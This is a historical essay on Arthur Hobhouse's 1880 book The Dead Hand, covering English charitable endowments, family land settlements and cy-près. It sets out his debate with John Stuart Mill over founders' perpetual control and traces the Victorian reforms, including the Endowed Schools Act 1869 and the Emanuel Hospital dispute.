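# Arthur Hobhouse's "The Dead Hand" (1880) and the problem of perpetual control

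## Hobhouse and the law of founders and settlements

*The Dead Hand* is a collection of seven addresses on English property law by Arthur Hobhouse (1819–1904), a barrister who became a charity commissioner and later a judge. Chatto & Windus published it in London in 1880. Hobhouse thought English law gave the dead far too much power over how the living use property. The Spectator, in a short notice of 20 March 1880, summarized his thesis as saying that the will of the dead should not interfere with "the advantages of the living", and added that he possibly put his views a little too strongly.

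The book deals with two legal devices, endowments and settlements. An endowment is property that trustees or a corporation hold permanently so that its income serves a stated purpose, such as supporting a school or an almshouse. The founder is the person who gives the property and sets the rules for its use. A settlement fixes in advance who will enjoy a family's property, often for a generation or more. Both create dead-hand control, which is binding power over property or institutions that lasts after the person who set the terms has died.

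### Hobhouse's career

Hobhouse was the youngest of nine children in a Somerset landowning family. After Eton and Balliol College, Oxford, he joined the bar in 1845 and practised in the Court of Chancery, the court that supervised trusts. He became a Queen's Counsel, a senior barrister, in 1862.

He also knew charity and trusteeship at first hand. As a law student he helped William Rogers, the clergyman of one of the poorest parishes in central London. *Lord Hobhouse*, a memoir by his nephew L. T. Hobhouse and the journalist J. L. Hammond (1905), quotes a later speech in which he said the parish had taught him that careless gifts easily demoralised people and that doles (regular handouts of money or goods) did nothing to lift chronic poverty. After his eldest brother died in 1862, he also took over many of the brother's trusteeships.

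A severe illness in 1863 weakened him, and in 1866 he gave up the bar for a seat on the Charity Commission, a body that Parliament had created in 1853 and left with few powers of its own. In 1869 he became one of three commissioners under the Endowed Schools Act, with authority to reorganise old grammar schools. He left for India in 1872 as legal member of the Governor-General's council and came home in 1877. The book therefore appeared after his main work on endowments had ended, though he wrote much of it during that work. From 1881 he sat on the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for the colonies and India, and he became a peer in 1885.

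### The seven addresses

Hobhouse, in *The dead hand*, took up seven subjects in this order:

- what England's charitable foundations are like
- how much authority founders have over their endowments
- gifts of property for public purposes
- married women's property
- how land passes from one owner to the next
- the effect of almsgiving charities on pauperism
- how to adapt old endowments to present needs

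Hobhouse gave the first lecture on the list, which is also the earliest, on 12 March 1868 at Sion College, a society of London clergy. The Online Books Page lists a separate printing from the same year. He gave two more lectures on founders in May and June 1869, and in the second he replied to the philosopher John Stuart Mill. He reprinted most of the book from the *Transactions* of the Social Science Association, a society whose yearly congresses brought together lawyers, officials and reformers.

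"The Dead Hand" also covers married women's property, which belonged to the law of settlements as much as to the law of marriage. Under the common law a wife's money and goods passed to her husband when they married, and richer families avoided this by settling property on trustees for her benefit.

### How a charitable trust binds later trustees

A founder transfers land or money to trustees, by deed during life or by will, and states a public purpose. The trustees become the legal owners, but they may use the property only for that purpose. If the founder tells them to keep the capital and spend the income, the fund need never run out. No private person has a claim to the benefit, so the Attorney General, acting for the public, can take the trustees to court if they misuse the property.

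When a trustee dies, a successor takes over both the property and the duty. The fund remains bound even if every trustee disappears. *The Construction of Charitable Gifts* (1975), a Canadian legal article, treats a charitable institution as merely a trustee for its purposes, so the gift survives as long as the purposes do, "even if the machinery has disappeared". The exception is the rare will in which the choice of those particular trustees mattered to the giver. Otherwise the court draws up a scheme, the official document that gives an endowment new governors or new purposes, and the fund continues.

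Hansard records that Lord Cranworth, the Lord Chancellor, described one result to the House of Lords on 3 May 1853. Jarvis's Charity, in a village on the edge of Radnorshire, had £3,000 or £4,000 a year to spend on meat, drink and medicine for the poor, and its founder had forbidden the trustees to spend anything on building. People moved in from neighbouring villages to share the benefits, cottages multiplied, and the charity became, in Cranworth's view, "an intolerable nuisance". Neither the trustees nor the Court of Chancery could redirect the money to a better use. The court could only carry out the founder's will and allow an application to Parliament for leave to spend part of the income on schools.

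### How a settlement ties up land

Landed families used a private arrangement, the strict settlement, which worked in a cycle. Suppose William owns an estate and his eldest son, Henry, is about to marry. They sign a deed that gives the land to William for his life, then to Henry for his life, and then to Henry's eldest son, who is not yet born. This grandson's interest is an entail, which passes down the line of direct heirs. The deed usually also charges the land with an income for Henry's widow and lump sums for his younger children.

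From then on neither William nor Henry owns the estate outright. Each takes the rents in turn, but unless the deed gives him a special power, he cannot sell the land or leave it by will. Henry's son, Charles, is the first person able to break the arrangement. He can end the entail at 21, but while Henry holds the estate for life, Charles needs his consent to end it completely. The family would normally make a new settlement at this point. Charles has no income of his own, so he is glad to accept an allowance from Henry. In return he takes an interest for his own life only, and the entail moves to his unborn son.

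No single deed could keep a family's land off the market for ever, but a family that made a new one in each generation could do so for a very long time, with nobody free to sell at any stage. The arrangement could fail because each renewal needed the agreement of a living heir, who might refuse or already be too deep in debt.

### Mortmain

"Dead hand" translates the legal term *mortmain*, from Old French. Catholic Answers' *Mortmain* (2019) explains that the term refers to land held by a corporation, and to the fact that such land becomes inalienable, or impossible to transfer. A feudal lord could expect payment when a landholder died, married or left a child as heir, but a medieval abbey never did any of these. Land given to an abbey therefore stopped yielding that revenue, and English kings restricted such gifts from the thirteenth century onwards.

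An Act of 1736 extended the policy to charity in general. It voided gifts of land to charity by will and required donors to give land by formal deed at least a year before death. A dying man could still leave money to charity. The Act regulated how land reached a charity but did not limit how long a valid gift would last.

In medieval usage, the dead hand was that of a corporation, which acquired land and never gave it up. By Hobhouse's time, reformers used the phrase for the founder, whose instructions outlived the conditions that had prompted them. *The City Parochial Charities* (2014), a historical article on London's old parish endowments, calls obsolescence "the inevitable destiny" of a great many perpetual gifts, especially those with specific and rigid terms.

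### The rule against perpetuities and the exemption for charity

English law did limit how far ahead an owner could control private property. The rule against perpetuities required a new interest in property to arise, if it arose at all, within a set period. Wilde (2021), in *The rule against perpetual trusts*, explains the traditional period, "lives in being plus 21 years". It starts at the date of the gift, which for a will is the date the testator dies. It ends 21 years after the death of the last relevant person who was alive at the start.

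If a will came into force in 1800 and named a grandchild aged five who died in 1875, and no other life was relevant, the period ended 21 years later, in 1896. The reasoning was that a giver should be able to provide for people he knew, and for the next generation until they came of age at 21. A will that left property to a firstborn child for life, then to that child's firstborn for life, and so on without end would sooner or later break the rule. However, the people whose lives measure the period need have no connection with the gift. Wilde points out that a settlor today can probably keep a trust going for well over a century by naming a group of healthy newborns.

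*Lloyd v Lloyd* (1852) established a companion rule for funds for private purposes. The will contained two provisions for the upkeep of a tomb. The court upheld the one that lasted only for the lives of certain people, and treated as void the one that set aside rents without limit of time. The founder could have tied up the same rents for ever if they had gone to an almshouse.

Charitable purposes were exempt from both limits. Judges justified the exemption by the good that charity did. In an 1875 case that Wilde quotes, Sir Montague Smith said the law aimed to stop people tying up property permanently, except for purposes "in some way useful or beneficial to the community". But courts judged whether a purpose was charitable at the time the gift was made and did not go back a hundred years later to ask whether it was still doing any good, so a purpose could stay exempt after it had stopped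 benefiting the community.

Some of the most senior people in law and politics disliked perpetual charitable foundations. Lord Campbell, then Lord Chancellor, said in 1860 that a man had a natural right to enjoy his property and leave it to his children, but none to devote it for ever to purposes "however fantastical, useless, or ludicrous". Earl Russell, a former prime minister, wrote to Hobhouse in April 1868 after receiving the Sion College lecture. In the letter, printed by Hobhouse and Hammond, he said that the limit of a life and 21 years gave some protection against private bequests, and that spendthrift heirs brought family estates onto the market, but that "charitable foundations are a perpetual mischief". In *The British Charity Commission and the Cy-pres Doctrine, 1853-94*, the historian S. R. Mealing similarly traces the difficulties of Victorian charity reform to the freedom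 to leave property by will combined with charities' exemption from the rule against perpetuities.

### Cy-près in the 1860s

The law had one way of changing a charity's purpose without an Act of Parliament. Under the doctrine of cy-près, old legal French for roughly "as near as possible", a court could redirect a charitable gift to a similar purpose when the original one failed. The doctrine developed to save gifts that would otherwise have failed. If a will left money to charity in vague terms, or for a purpose that turned out to be illegal, the court chose a similar lawful purpose. Mealing remarks that reformers who wanted to use the doctrine against founders were in effect trying to reverse its original function.

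By the nineteenth century courts mostly applied cy-près when the founder's method could no longer work or the fund had grown beyond what the purpose could absorb. In two exceptional cases, the charities had very large sums to spare. Thomas Betton had left half the income of his charity to buy the freedom of British slaves held by the Turks. When there were no such slaves left and that share had reached £3,500 a year, the court in 1844 gave it to Church of England schools. In 1859 another court gave a school the surplus from a Mrs Ashton's charity in Dunstable, which owed six almswomen six pounds a year each and had an income of about £6,000.

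A purpose that was merely useless did not qualify. Sir John Romilly, Master of the Rolls and one of the most senior judges in Chancery, said in 1859 that the court would not modernise a charitable trust even of the "most useless description", as History Today's *Good for Nothing* reports. Hobhouse practised in Romilly's court, and when Hobhouse left the bar in 1866, Romilly wrote that no one there gave him more assistance. The Charity Commission likewise wrote in its report for 1860 that nobody could divert a founder's funds "so long as a strict compliance with his directions continues to be practicable", however old the foundation and however much the neighbourhood had changed.

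Hobhouse summarised the law as having regard to "not the living public but the dead founders", and Mealing accepts that as a fair account. No court would have upheld an almshouse for scorpions, but few purposes were absurd enough to be rejected. The doctrine began to loosen in the 1860s. In cases of 1864 and 1869, judges altered a founder's arrangements because changed circumstances had made them undesirable, though not impossible. The judges did not openly admit to overriding the founder, however, and a trustee in 1868 could not have counted on similar treatment.

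### The number and size of English charities

Official inquiries between 1818 and 1837 had tried to list every endowed charity in the country, and a further commission reported on them in 1850. The total usually cited from that work is 28,840 charitable trusts, of which 22,760, or nearly four in five, had incomes under £30 a year. Cranworth gave both figures to the Lords in 1853, though he doubted whether the list was complete.

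Other statements from the period do not match exactly. According to Hansard, Lord Truro, Cranworth's predecessor but one, told the Lords in June 1851 that the 28,840 charities were in England and Wales. He said that more than 13,000 had under £5 a year, another 5,000 had under £10, and another 4,000 to 5,000 had under £100. That makes 22,000 to 23,000 below £100, about the number that Cranworth placed below £30, so one of the two chancellors probably had a bracket wrong. Hansard also records that a Mr Turner told the Commons in July 1850 that 23,746 charities had under £30. All three described a large number of very small funds. Truro put the income of all charities in the United Kingdom at £1.2 million a year.

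Much of the money went to schools and to the poor. The Schools Inquiry Commission of the 1860s examined 2,957 endowed schools with a gross income of £593,281 a year. In 1877 the Charity Commission found that trusts for doles had £383,029 a year, which made them the third largest category. It also found that funds for apprenticing poor children had more than twice the endowment of Nonconformist chapels.

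The small size of most trusts made the founder's terms even harder to change. A charity with £30 a year had capital of between £600 and £1,000, and Cranworth told the Lords that a Chancery suit would use up all of it even if the suit succeeded. A private Act of Parliament cost at least £600. He concluded that 22,760 charities were "practically without the pale of the law". The Charity Commission, which charged no fees, made advice and routine changes affordable from 1853, but it had to follow the same cy-près doctrine as the judges.

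## Hobhouse's case against founders, and Mill's defence of them

Hobhouse attacked the authority of founders most fully in his June 1869 lecture, where he replied to Mill. Mill's essay "Endowments" had appeared in the *Fortnightly Review* that April (reprinted in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume V*, 1967). Mill wanted founders to keep control of their gifts for a limited time. Hobhouse complained that people who disliked the whole discussion were already quoting Mill as a reason to do nothing. He also said that real arguments for founders were so scarce that it was refreshing to meet one.

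### The living giver and the dead one

Hobhouse agreed with Mill that adults should be free to act as they please, including in how they spend money, unless they clearly injure someone else, and that doubtful cases should be decided in favour of freedom. In the lecture, which Hobhouse and Hammond quote at length, he argued that this freedom is safe when a living person spends money on a public object. An original or eccentric plan requires its author to spend money and effort, and it may fail or make him look ridiculous, so few people will attempt one unless they strongly believe they are right. Hobhouse called this a "tolerably sure guarantee" and thought the exceptions too few to matter.

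A gift that takes effect at death has no such guarantee. The giver keeps his money for as long as he can use it, and he never hears the complaints. Hobhouse asked what assurance the public had that such a person would feel any responsibility, or would correct his fancies on sober reflection. He concluded that the case for letting people spend freely while alive did not extend to their wills.

One of Hobhouse's examples was Thomas Nash, who left £50 a year to the bell-ringers of Bath Abbey, with the mayor, the senior alderman and the town clerk as trustees. On 14 May, the anniversary of Nash's wedding, the ringers had to muffle the bells and ring "solemn and doleful changes" from eight in the morning until eight at night, with breaks for refreshment. On the anniversary of his death they had to ring merry peals for the same hours, to celebrate his "happy release from domestic tyranny and wretchedness".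 They received £25 for each day. The will also hinted that Mrs Nash was having an affair with a clergyman. If Nash had paid for the bells while he was alive, he would have had to face his wife, the clergyman and the rest of Bath.

The argument fits Nash well, though it understates what a testator gives up. A testator who leaves money to bell-ringers takes it from relatives or friends, and many people care about that. The argument also supports examining a gift when the giver dies, but not limiting how long the gift lasts. A sensible gift could pass the examination and still bind trustees for ever.

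In Hobhouse's second example, the lord of the manor of Barton founded a school in 1807 for forty poor children from several parishes. The lord of the manor chose all forty. Every child learned to read, but only those the lord thought fit could go on to what Hobhouse sarcastically called the "dangerous arts of writing or arithmetic". Hobhouse asked whether the public ought to submit to this experiment for 50 or 100 years.

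He did not say that the lord had founded the school by will. If the lord founded it in his lifetime, then paying for it and facing his neighbours did not guarantee his good sense. By 1869 the restriction was 62 years old, and whoever held the manor could still decide which children learned to write. The Barton school is therefore better evidence against long-lasting rules than against wills.

### Rights after death, and foresight

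Mill wrote of people disposing of "money of their own" after death, a phrase Hobhouse repeated in inverted commas. Hobhouse thought reform had no chance until the nation learned to value the right to dispose of property after death "more nearly at its true value".

The economist William Ellis, who had founded a group of schools, stated the underlying theory more bluntly in a letter to Hobhouse in July 1869. Ellis wrote that more than half the world believed in natural rights of property that did not end with death. He thought that all property rights came from law, or the will of society, and that the general well-being was the only test of what they should be. Ellis told Hobhouse, "You carry me with you entirely", but the wording of the theory is Ellis's.

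The theory that all property rights come from law does not distinguish dead owners from living ones, because the rights of the living come from law too. That distinction has to rest on the test of general well-being. A legislature that applied the test might still give founders considerable power if it thought their gifts did enough good.

Both men also relied on the fact that a founder cannot know what later generations will need. The last address in Hobhouse's book is about adjusting endowments to "the needs of the times". Mill saw good reason to stop owners from binding property to a public purpose "beyond the probable limits of human foresight", but within those limits he wanted to leave them as much freedom as possible.

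### Mill's defence

Mill opposed perpetual endowments. He called it a "superstition" that a man who owned land or money five hundred years ago could decide its use for as long as the nation lasted. He thought reformers had nearly won that argument, because the House of Commons had just voted to take away the endowments of the Protestant Church in Ireland. But he worried about the reaction.

J. G. Fitch, who had done much to expose abuses in endowed charities, had proposed banning gifts to public purposes unless they were made through a recognised body under public control. He argued that education and poor relief needed organisation and fixed principles. Mill replied that the same reasoning would forbid a private person to open a school in his own lifetime, and would eventually give a parliamentary majority a monopoly of education and charity.

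Mill began his own argument by claiming that human improvement depends on "variety, not uniformity". Private foundations compete with public ones, and some will do better. They also protect minorities, whose needs a majority is likely to overlook. Mill saw no reason for respect for a donor's wishes to stop at death, unless the power to make a will was itself a nuisance. If people could leave money to their friends, they should be able to leave it to the public.

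Mill then treated an endowment as an experiment. He argued that only a trial can show whether an idea works, so the law should let the trial run to its end. A new practice might become accepted within fifty or a hundred years, and the State could then use the money for something else. He thought even a failure was useful, because it kept discussion going and made people defend the prevailing custom on its merits.

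The scheme he proposed had definite rules:

- The founder's terms would hold for a fixed period. Mill suggested half a century or a century, and left open whether every kind of endowment should have the same term.
- During that period the State could not ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. It could step in only to prevent "a clear and positive public mischief", and then it had to stay as close as possible to the people the founder meant to help. Money for doles, for example, might go to a school for the children of the same poor.
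- After the period the State could change the purpose entirely, but only to another permanent purpose, so that a government short of money would not be tempted to spend the fund.

Mill made a separate argument for endowed schools. He wrote that competition produces good work only if the customer can pay, cares about the product and can judge its quality. Parents buying education often met none of these conditions. An endowed school could put quality before profit and wait years for its results to show, and so could give parents a standard for judging private schools.

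This is a strong case for having endowed schools, but it gives little support to founders' control over them. Mill supported a plan by the Schools Inquiry Commission to pool each district's endowments and spend them mainly on the higher education of able children from poor families. This would have meant overriding many founders' instructions. He also wanted equal provision for girls, and pointed out that Christ's Hospital, founded for both sexes, had 18 girls and 1,192 boys.

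### What they agreed on, and how long a founder should rule

Hobhouse himself listed two points on which he and Mill agreed. Both would interfere at once with gifts that did clear harm, such as doles, and both would end the founder's control after some period. Hobhouse accepted these points "heartily", but said that the public had accepted neither and that powerful interests opposed both. His account of the law was more accurate than Mill's. Mill could point to a vote in the Commons, but the courts were still enforcing useless trusts that could be carried out.

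Ellis thought the two men would differ very little if they had to act together. John Morley, who edited the review that had printed Mill's essay, told Hobhouse that his side of the question was perhaps the more important to remember.

Hobhouse and Mill differed most over the fixed term. Mill would have let a founder's terms stand for fifty or a hundred years unless the State could prove they did harm. Hobhouse thought this reasoning "absolutely fatal to all effective reform", because a useless gift can seldom be proved harmful. Under Mill's rule, the ringing of Nash's bells could have continued for decades.

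Other people who accepted a time limit wanted a shorter one. The Spectator's *Mr Mill on Endowments* (1869) agreed that a posthumous experiment deserved a fair trial, but thought thirty to forty years ample. It said that many such schemes were silly from the start and that a generation was long enough to tell. Two of Hobhouse's other correspondents, the judge William Page Wood and the politician Robert Lowe, had also proposed limits. The proposals give very different results when applied to the Barton school.

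| Proposal | How long the founder's terms would bind | When the State could have revised the 1807 school |
|---|---|---|
| Mill | 50 to 100 years | between 1857 and 1907 |
| The Spectator | 30 to 40 years | between 1837 and 1847 |
| Page Wood | a life in being plus 21 years | 21 years after the death of the person chosen |
| Lowe | 21 years | 1828 |

Under Mill's longer term, the lord of the manor could have kept children from learning to write until the twentieth century, unless the State had classed the rule as a positive mischief.

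### The 250-year challenge

Hobhouse distrusted abstract reasoning on practical subjects, so he tested Mill's theory against history. He argued that if binding bequests were a good way to try out new ideas, the previous 250 years should have produced many valuable discoveries through them, since English law had favoured gifts to public uses more than the law of any other country and English testators had been richer. He challenged Mill and his supporters to name one institution of acknowledged value that had begun in a bequest and could never have flourished without it, and promised to examine any example they sent. He had never found one himself, but he had seen very many cases in which the power to make such bequests had demoralised the testator and everyone affected.

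The challenge was somewhat unfair, because almost nobody can prove that an institution could never have flourished without a particular gift, and most gifts by living people would fail the same test. The challenge also addressed only part of Mill's case, since a bequest may protect a minority's way of life without leading to any discovery. Hobhouse had learned about endowments largely as a charity commissioner, and commissioners see more of troubled charities than of well-run ones.

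Still, there had been tens of thousands of endowments, and Mill's own examples were weak. He mentioned Cornell University in the United States, which required its students to do manual work, but its founder, Ezra Cornell, was still alive, which made him the kind of giver Hobhouse trusted.

Mill's other example did better. Thomas Brown had left money to the University of London for a hospital to treat sick animals, and the newspapers had made fun of him. Mill thought the hospital would be highly useful, and wrote that a person willing to spend money in that way "is not born once in several centuries". According to Vauxhall History, Brown left £20,000 for an institution to study and treat diseases of useful animals, within a mile of Westminster, Southwark or Dublin. If the University did not set it up within 19 years, the money would go to Dublin to pay for professorships of languages. AIM25's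 *University of London Brown Animal Sanatory Institution* dates the bequest to 1852 and records that the University let the fund grow to £33,800 before it built the institution in 1871. The law of mortmain prevented the University from buying land with Brown's money, so two living donors paid for the site.

The institution went on to do important work. *The Brown Animal Sanatory Institution* (Wilson, 1979) recounts that Victor Horsley, who ran the institution from 1884 to 1890, removed the thyroid gland from monkeys, cats and dogs to find out what it did. After six or seven weeks, adult monkeys died of myxoedema, a condition Swiss surgeons had seen in patients after goitre operations. The results showed that removing the gland was the wrong treatment, and Horsley proposed transplanting a sheep's thyroid into the patient. Doctors later gave thyroid by mouth instead. Horsley's successor, Charles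 Sherrington, mapped the areas of skin served by each spinal nerve root and found that they overlapped. Another superintendent, W. S. Greenfield, developed a vaccine against anthrax.

Hobhouse could not have known any of this in 1869, but it is the kind of case he asked for, and it meets at least half of his test. The institution began in a bequest, and its value is beyond dispute. It is harder to tell whether the discoveries depended on the bequest. Horsley began studying the thyroid because a medical society asked him to, and he might have done the work elsewhere. But an early account quoted by Wilson called the Brown the chief centre in London for advanced research in pathology and physiology, so he had few other places to do it.

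Brown's own purpose fared less well, since the institution's research into animal diseases produced little apart from the work on rabies and anthrax. The superintendents were all medical men, and there were hardly any veterinary researchers to join them. The best results came from scientists who used a veterinary institution to study the human body. Mill was right that the public would have lost something if ridicule had stopped the gift. But much of the gain came from living scientists' freedom to choose their own problems, which is closer to what Hobhouse wanted.

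### Settlements of land

Hobhouse's thesis covered settlements of family land as well as charities, but the arguments about founders do not all carry over with equal force.

The argument about cost is weaker for strict settlements. A landowner and his heir who sign one both give up the power to sell, so they feel some of the inconvenience themselves. The argument about foresight is stronger, because the deed gives the land to a grandson who has not been born. Mill saw good reason to forbid a binding gift to "an unborn individual whom they cannot know", and he also opposed endowments that kept land off the market.

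In a letter of advice to a nephew, Hobhouse wrote that good management of an estate depended on small matters, such as settling questions with tenants, repairing buildings and sometimes providing labourers' cottages. A man who holds the land only for his life has less reason to pay for these, since the benefit may go to the next holder. He may also be unable to sell a field to raise the money.

### Would people stop giving?

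A common objection to Hobhouse was that people would give less if they knew the State might later change the terms of their gifts. The Spectator, in its 1880 notice, thought the Reformation was a good counterexample, since it began with wholesale attacks on endowments and ended with "a very rich harvest of them".

That shows that donors can recover from a severe shock, but reform may still discourage giving. Donors might have given even more if the Crown had left the old foundations alone. Protestant donors may also have believed that the Crown was attacking only monasteries and prayers for the dead, and that a new school or almshouse would be safe.

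The effect probably depends on the kind of change a donor expects. In December 1894 The Spectator imagined a man who leaves money to light his town and specifies oil lamps, because they are better than candles. It thought that refusing electricity out of respect for his will would be absurd, though it accepted such changes only "within certain limits". A donor who wants a well-lit town has no reason to fear trustees who install electric lamps, but he might be reluctant to give if he thought they could spend the money on a racecourse. Even then, Mill's fixed term offers some reassurance, since the donor knows that his plan will be followed for several decades.

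### Two modern philosophers

In 2019, Barry Lam found no principled ground for giving the dead rights over wealth. If he is right, Mill loses part of his case for a fixed term. Mill called setting a founder's wishes aside too early an offence "both against liberty and against property", but a dead founder without rights cannot be wronged in this way. Mill's argument from experiments would still hold, because living people benefit from them. A legislature could therefore still let a founder's terms stand for fifty years for the public's sake, but it could choose thirty if thirty worked as well. Nash's bequest would have no claim to protection, since it tested no idea and served no minority.

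Theodore Lechterman (2023) takes a narrower view, objecting to dead-hand control only to the extent that the dead could not judge well for later conditions. Mill similarly wanted the founder's terms to last for as long as "individual foresight can reasonably be supposed to cover". On this view, a broad purpose can reasonably last longer than a detailed rule, and any rule should give way sooner where conditions change quickly. The Barton restriction looks weak by this standard, because a founder in 1807 was poorly placed to decide how much schooling a poor child would need two generations later.

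Nash's case is harder to explain on Lechterman's terms. He knew exactly what the bells would sound like and whom they would hurt, and his instructions were as spiteful in the first year as they would have been in the fiftieth. Hobhouse's point about the giver who never has to face the consequences explains what was wrong with them, which a lack of foresight cannot do.

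## The reforms of English charity and land law

### Cranworth's bill of 1853

Parliament had a chance to deal with many of Hobhouse's complaints fifteen years before he made them. Lord Cranworth's original bill to create the Charity Commission would have let the commissioners move a charity's money to any other charitable purpose in four cases, which Hobhouse and Hammond list:

- the original purpose had failed
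- the charity was causing pauperism or immorality
- the charity was too small to do much alone and could usefully join others
- the charity was sixty years old and did no good, or very little for its value

The commissioners would have laid each scheme before Parliament. A scheme that the charity's governors accepted would have become law after three months unless Parliament annulled it, while one they refused would have had to pass like any other bill. According to Mealing, the City of London's livery companies (the old trade guilds), a missionary society, the bishop of London and various lawyers all attacked the plan. Parliament removed the four cases and left the commissioners with a power to propose schemes, each of which needed its own Act.

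That power achieved very little. In 1869 W. E. Forster, the minister for education, told the Commons that the commission had carried only eighteen bills in fifteen years, nine of them for schools. Robert Lowe explained that once anyone objected to the details, MPs had to choose between two accounts of the facts, which they disliked doing, so the bill failed. The scheme for Etwall Hospital passed only after losing a clause that would have widened the area that could benefit, which left £3,000 a year to 58 labourers. From 1860 the commissioners could apply cy-près themselves, but if a charity had £50 a year or more, they needed a request from a majority of its trustees.

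### The Endowed Schools Act 1869

Parliament first accepted reform in schools. The government had appointed the Schools Inquiry Commission in 1864, four years before Hobhouse's first lecture, so this reform did not begin with him. The inquiry gave Forster many examples of neglect. At one school in the south of England, the master kept two carriages in the boarders' dining room and had turned the large dormitory into a billiard room. Another school had a net income of £792 a year and a head master who taught three boys. In Suffolk, age or illness hampered the masters of more than a quarter of the grammar schools.

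Forster's Act set up a separate Endowed Schools Commission with three members, Lord Lyttelton, Hobhouse and Canon Robinson. It left out the seven leading public schools, which had their own legislation. The bill originally covered endowments more than thirty years old, but MPs raised the figure to fifty, as an opponent, A. J. B. Beresford Hope, recalled in Hansard. That was the shorter of the two periods Mill had suggested. The Barton school, founded in 1807, was old enough for the commissioners to revise.

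Each of the three commissioners took one part of England and sent an assistant to negotiate a scheme with a school's governors. The commissioners then approved the scheme together and passed it to the government's education committee. Governors could appeal to the Queen in Council, but only on the ground that the scheme was unlawful. Finally, the scheme lay before Parliament for forty days and became law unless either House voted against it.

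The last stage made the greatest difference. Under the 1853 Act a scheme died if Parliament did nothing, so an opponent could usually win by causing delay. The 1869 Act made a scheme law unless Parliament acted to stop it, and gave the governors no veto. This went further than Cranworth's bill, which would have sent any scheme the governors rejected through Parliament as an ordinary bill. Members of Parliament challenged only ten of the commissioners' schemes.

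Hobhouse did much to make the Act work, but he did not bring it about. H. J. Roby, the commission's secretary, recalled that Hobhouse settled many of the legal difficulties from the start and wrote most of its general report of 1872. Hobhouse said that he had joined reluctantly and had thought the Act many years premature. His lectures made the appointment controversial. Lord Salisbury, a leading Conservative, said he could not see what chance a school would have in "Mr. Hobhouse's clutches". Hobhouse later answered a similar attack by saying that judges often criticised a law and still applied it faithfully.

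### Emanuel Hospital

The commission's hardest fight was over Emanuel Hospital. In the 1590s Lady Dacre had left a Yorkshire manor to support twenty poor old people and bring up twenty poor children in Westminster. A royal charter later put the Lord Mayor and Aldermen of London in charge. As the rents grew, they took in more children, and by 1871 the hospital housed about twenty almspeople and boarded, clothed and taught just over sixty boys and girls. The aldermen took turns choosing the children.

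Roby suggested tackling the rich Westminster endowments early, and Hobhouse took up the idea. The commissioners proposed to merge Emanuel with three neighbouring charities, which together taught about 147 children. The money would support two day schools of 300 pupils each and a boarding school that would start with 150 and grow to 300. Most parents would pay fees, up to £6 a year for a day pupil and about £25 for a boarder. A third of the exhibitions, or free places, would go to the best pupils from elementary schools, a third to orphans and a third to the winners of an open competition. The aldermen would hold three of the twenty seats on the new governing body.

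The City fought back hard. The Spectator's *Emanuel Hospital* (1871) describes an "intemperate" statement that the Corporation sent to every endowed school in the kingdom. The Lord Mayor held a protest meeting at which Lord Buckhurst, a relation of Lady Dacre, objected in her name. Hobhouse stayed in London to brief ministers and complained about having to answer "at least fifty lies crammed into as many paragraphs". The Corporation weakened its own case by admitting in one paper that the school made no attempt to bring on able children, because the country would still need "hewers of wood and drawers of water".

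Hansard's *Motion for an Address* records the debate in the Lords on 30 June 1871, when Salisbury argued that the commissioners were taking money from the poor and giving it to the middle class. He had found that 23 of 57 existing pupils were orphans. The families of 28 others, whose incomes he had found, had on average sixpence a day to keep each child. He reckoned that only a parent with £200 a year could afford the boarding fees, and said that examinations for children as young as seven would favour those whose parents had already paid for teaching. Lord Cairns, a former Lord Chancellor, compared the plan to a hospital for consumptives that admitted the patients with the healthiest lungs. Lyttelton had given them a further argument by saying that the middle class would get "the lion's share" of certain endowments.

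The commissioners' supporters replied that the Elementary Education Act of 1870 had changed what poor children needed. The public now had a duty to provide elementary schools, but a clever child from a poor home had almost no way to go further. Lord Ripon, speaking for the government, contrasted 64 places that the aldermen could award with schools for 900. Lord Halifax said that to enter, a child would only have to read a simple story and write legibly.

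Forster's 1873 figures for an amended version of the scheme partly support both sides. The new schools would give free board and teaching to 60 children and free teaching to another 120, with help towards the fees of others. The four old schools had 92 boarders and 55 day pupils. More children would therefore study free, and would learn more, but there would probably be fewer free boarding places. The plan would help able children whose parents could feed them, but it was worse for destitute children who needed a home. The old system also excluded some of the poorest, since the aldermen accepted only the children of householders who had lived in the same place for three years, which ruled out families in lodgings.

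Salisbury also complained of a broken promise. Forster had told the Commons in 1869 that well-managed schools "need fear nothing" from the bill, and the commissioners did not accuse the aldermen of mismanagement. The Act did not limit the commissioners to cases of proven abuse, a restriction that a committee of MPs had rejected by 18 votes to 2. But anyone who had relied on Forster's speech had reason to feel misled.

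The Lords rejected the scheme by 64 votes to 56, and the Queen withheld her assent. The commissioners prepared an amended version, which the City challenged before the Queen in Council but failed to stop. When it reached the Commons in May 1873, Hobhouse was in India, but his lectures featured in the debate. R. W. Crawford, an MP for the City, quoted his demand that "the grasp of the dead hand should be shaken off absolutely and finally" and his remark that people who gave to public uses were more "under the sway of the baser passions" than others. Beresford Hope warned instead against "the dead hand of a State Department". Gladstone, the prime minister, answered that the commissioners' opinions had no bearing on whether the scheme was good. The Commons upheld it by 286 votes to 238. Hobhouse's lectures had probably helped his opponents in Parliament more than they helped his friends. Roby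 later called the reorganised schools a great success.

### The end of the commission

Soon after the commission's victory, the Conservatives won the election of 1874 and passed an Act that abolished it and gave its powers to the Charity Commission. On 14 July, the day of the bill's second reading (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*), Hobhouse wrote that the 1869 Act had come "ten, or perhaps thirty, years too early". He thought it had passed only because everyone was preoccupied with the Irish Church, and that the commissioners surprised nine-tenths of society when they began to use it. He compared them to the first Poor Law commissioners of 1834, who had also become unpopular by honestly applying a new law.

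Thirty years later, Hobhouse still believed that the City's accusations of robbery had greatly influenced the 1874 election, but he was not a neutral witness, and the Liberals had other troubles. Lord Davey, who later acted as the commissioners' counsel, admired their work but doubted that it was wise to attack the most powerful corporations first. Roby thought that Hobhouse behaved too much like a judge and found it hard to understand why trustees were so attached to a founder's rules.

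Hobhouse may have been right that the public was not ready for the commissioners, but later governments kept the commissioners' main power, which was to redirect school endowments without regard to the founder's will. The Charity Commission held this power until 1900, when the Board of Education took over the work.

### The City parochial charities

Hobhouse's influence on legislation is easiest to trace in the City of London Parochial Charities Act 1883. The City had more than a hundred small parishes, many with old endowments for their churches and their poor. *The City Parochial Charities* puts the income of these funds at £66,550 in 1865 and £99,575 in 1876. By then few people lived in the City. A survey in May 1880 counted 4,837 people in 55 churches with seats for 27,500, and only 2,784 of those people were judged to have come of their own accord.

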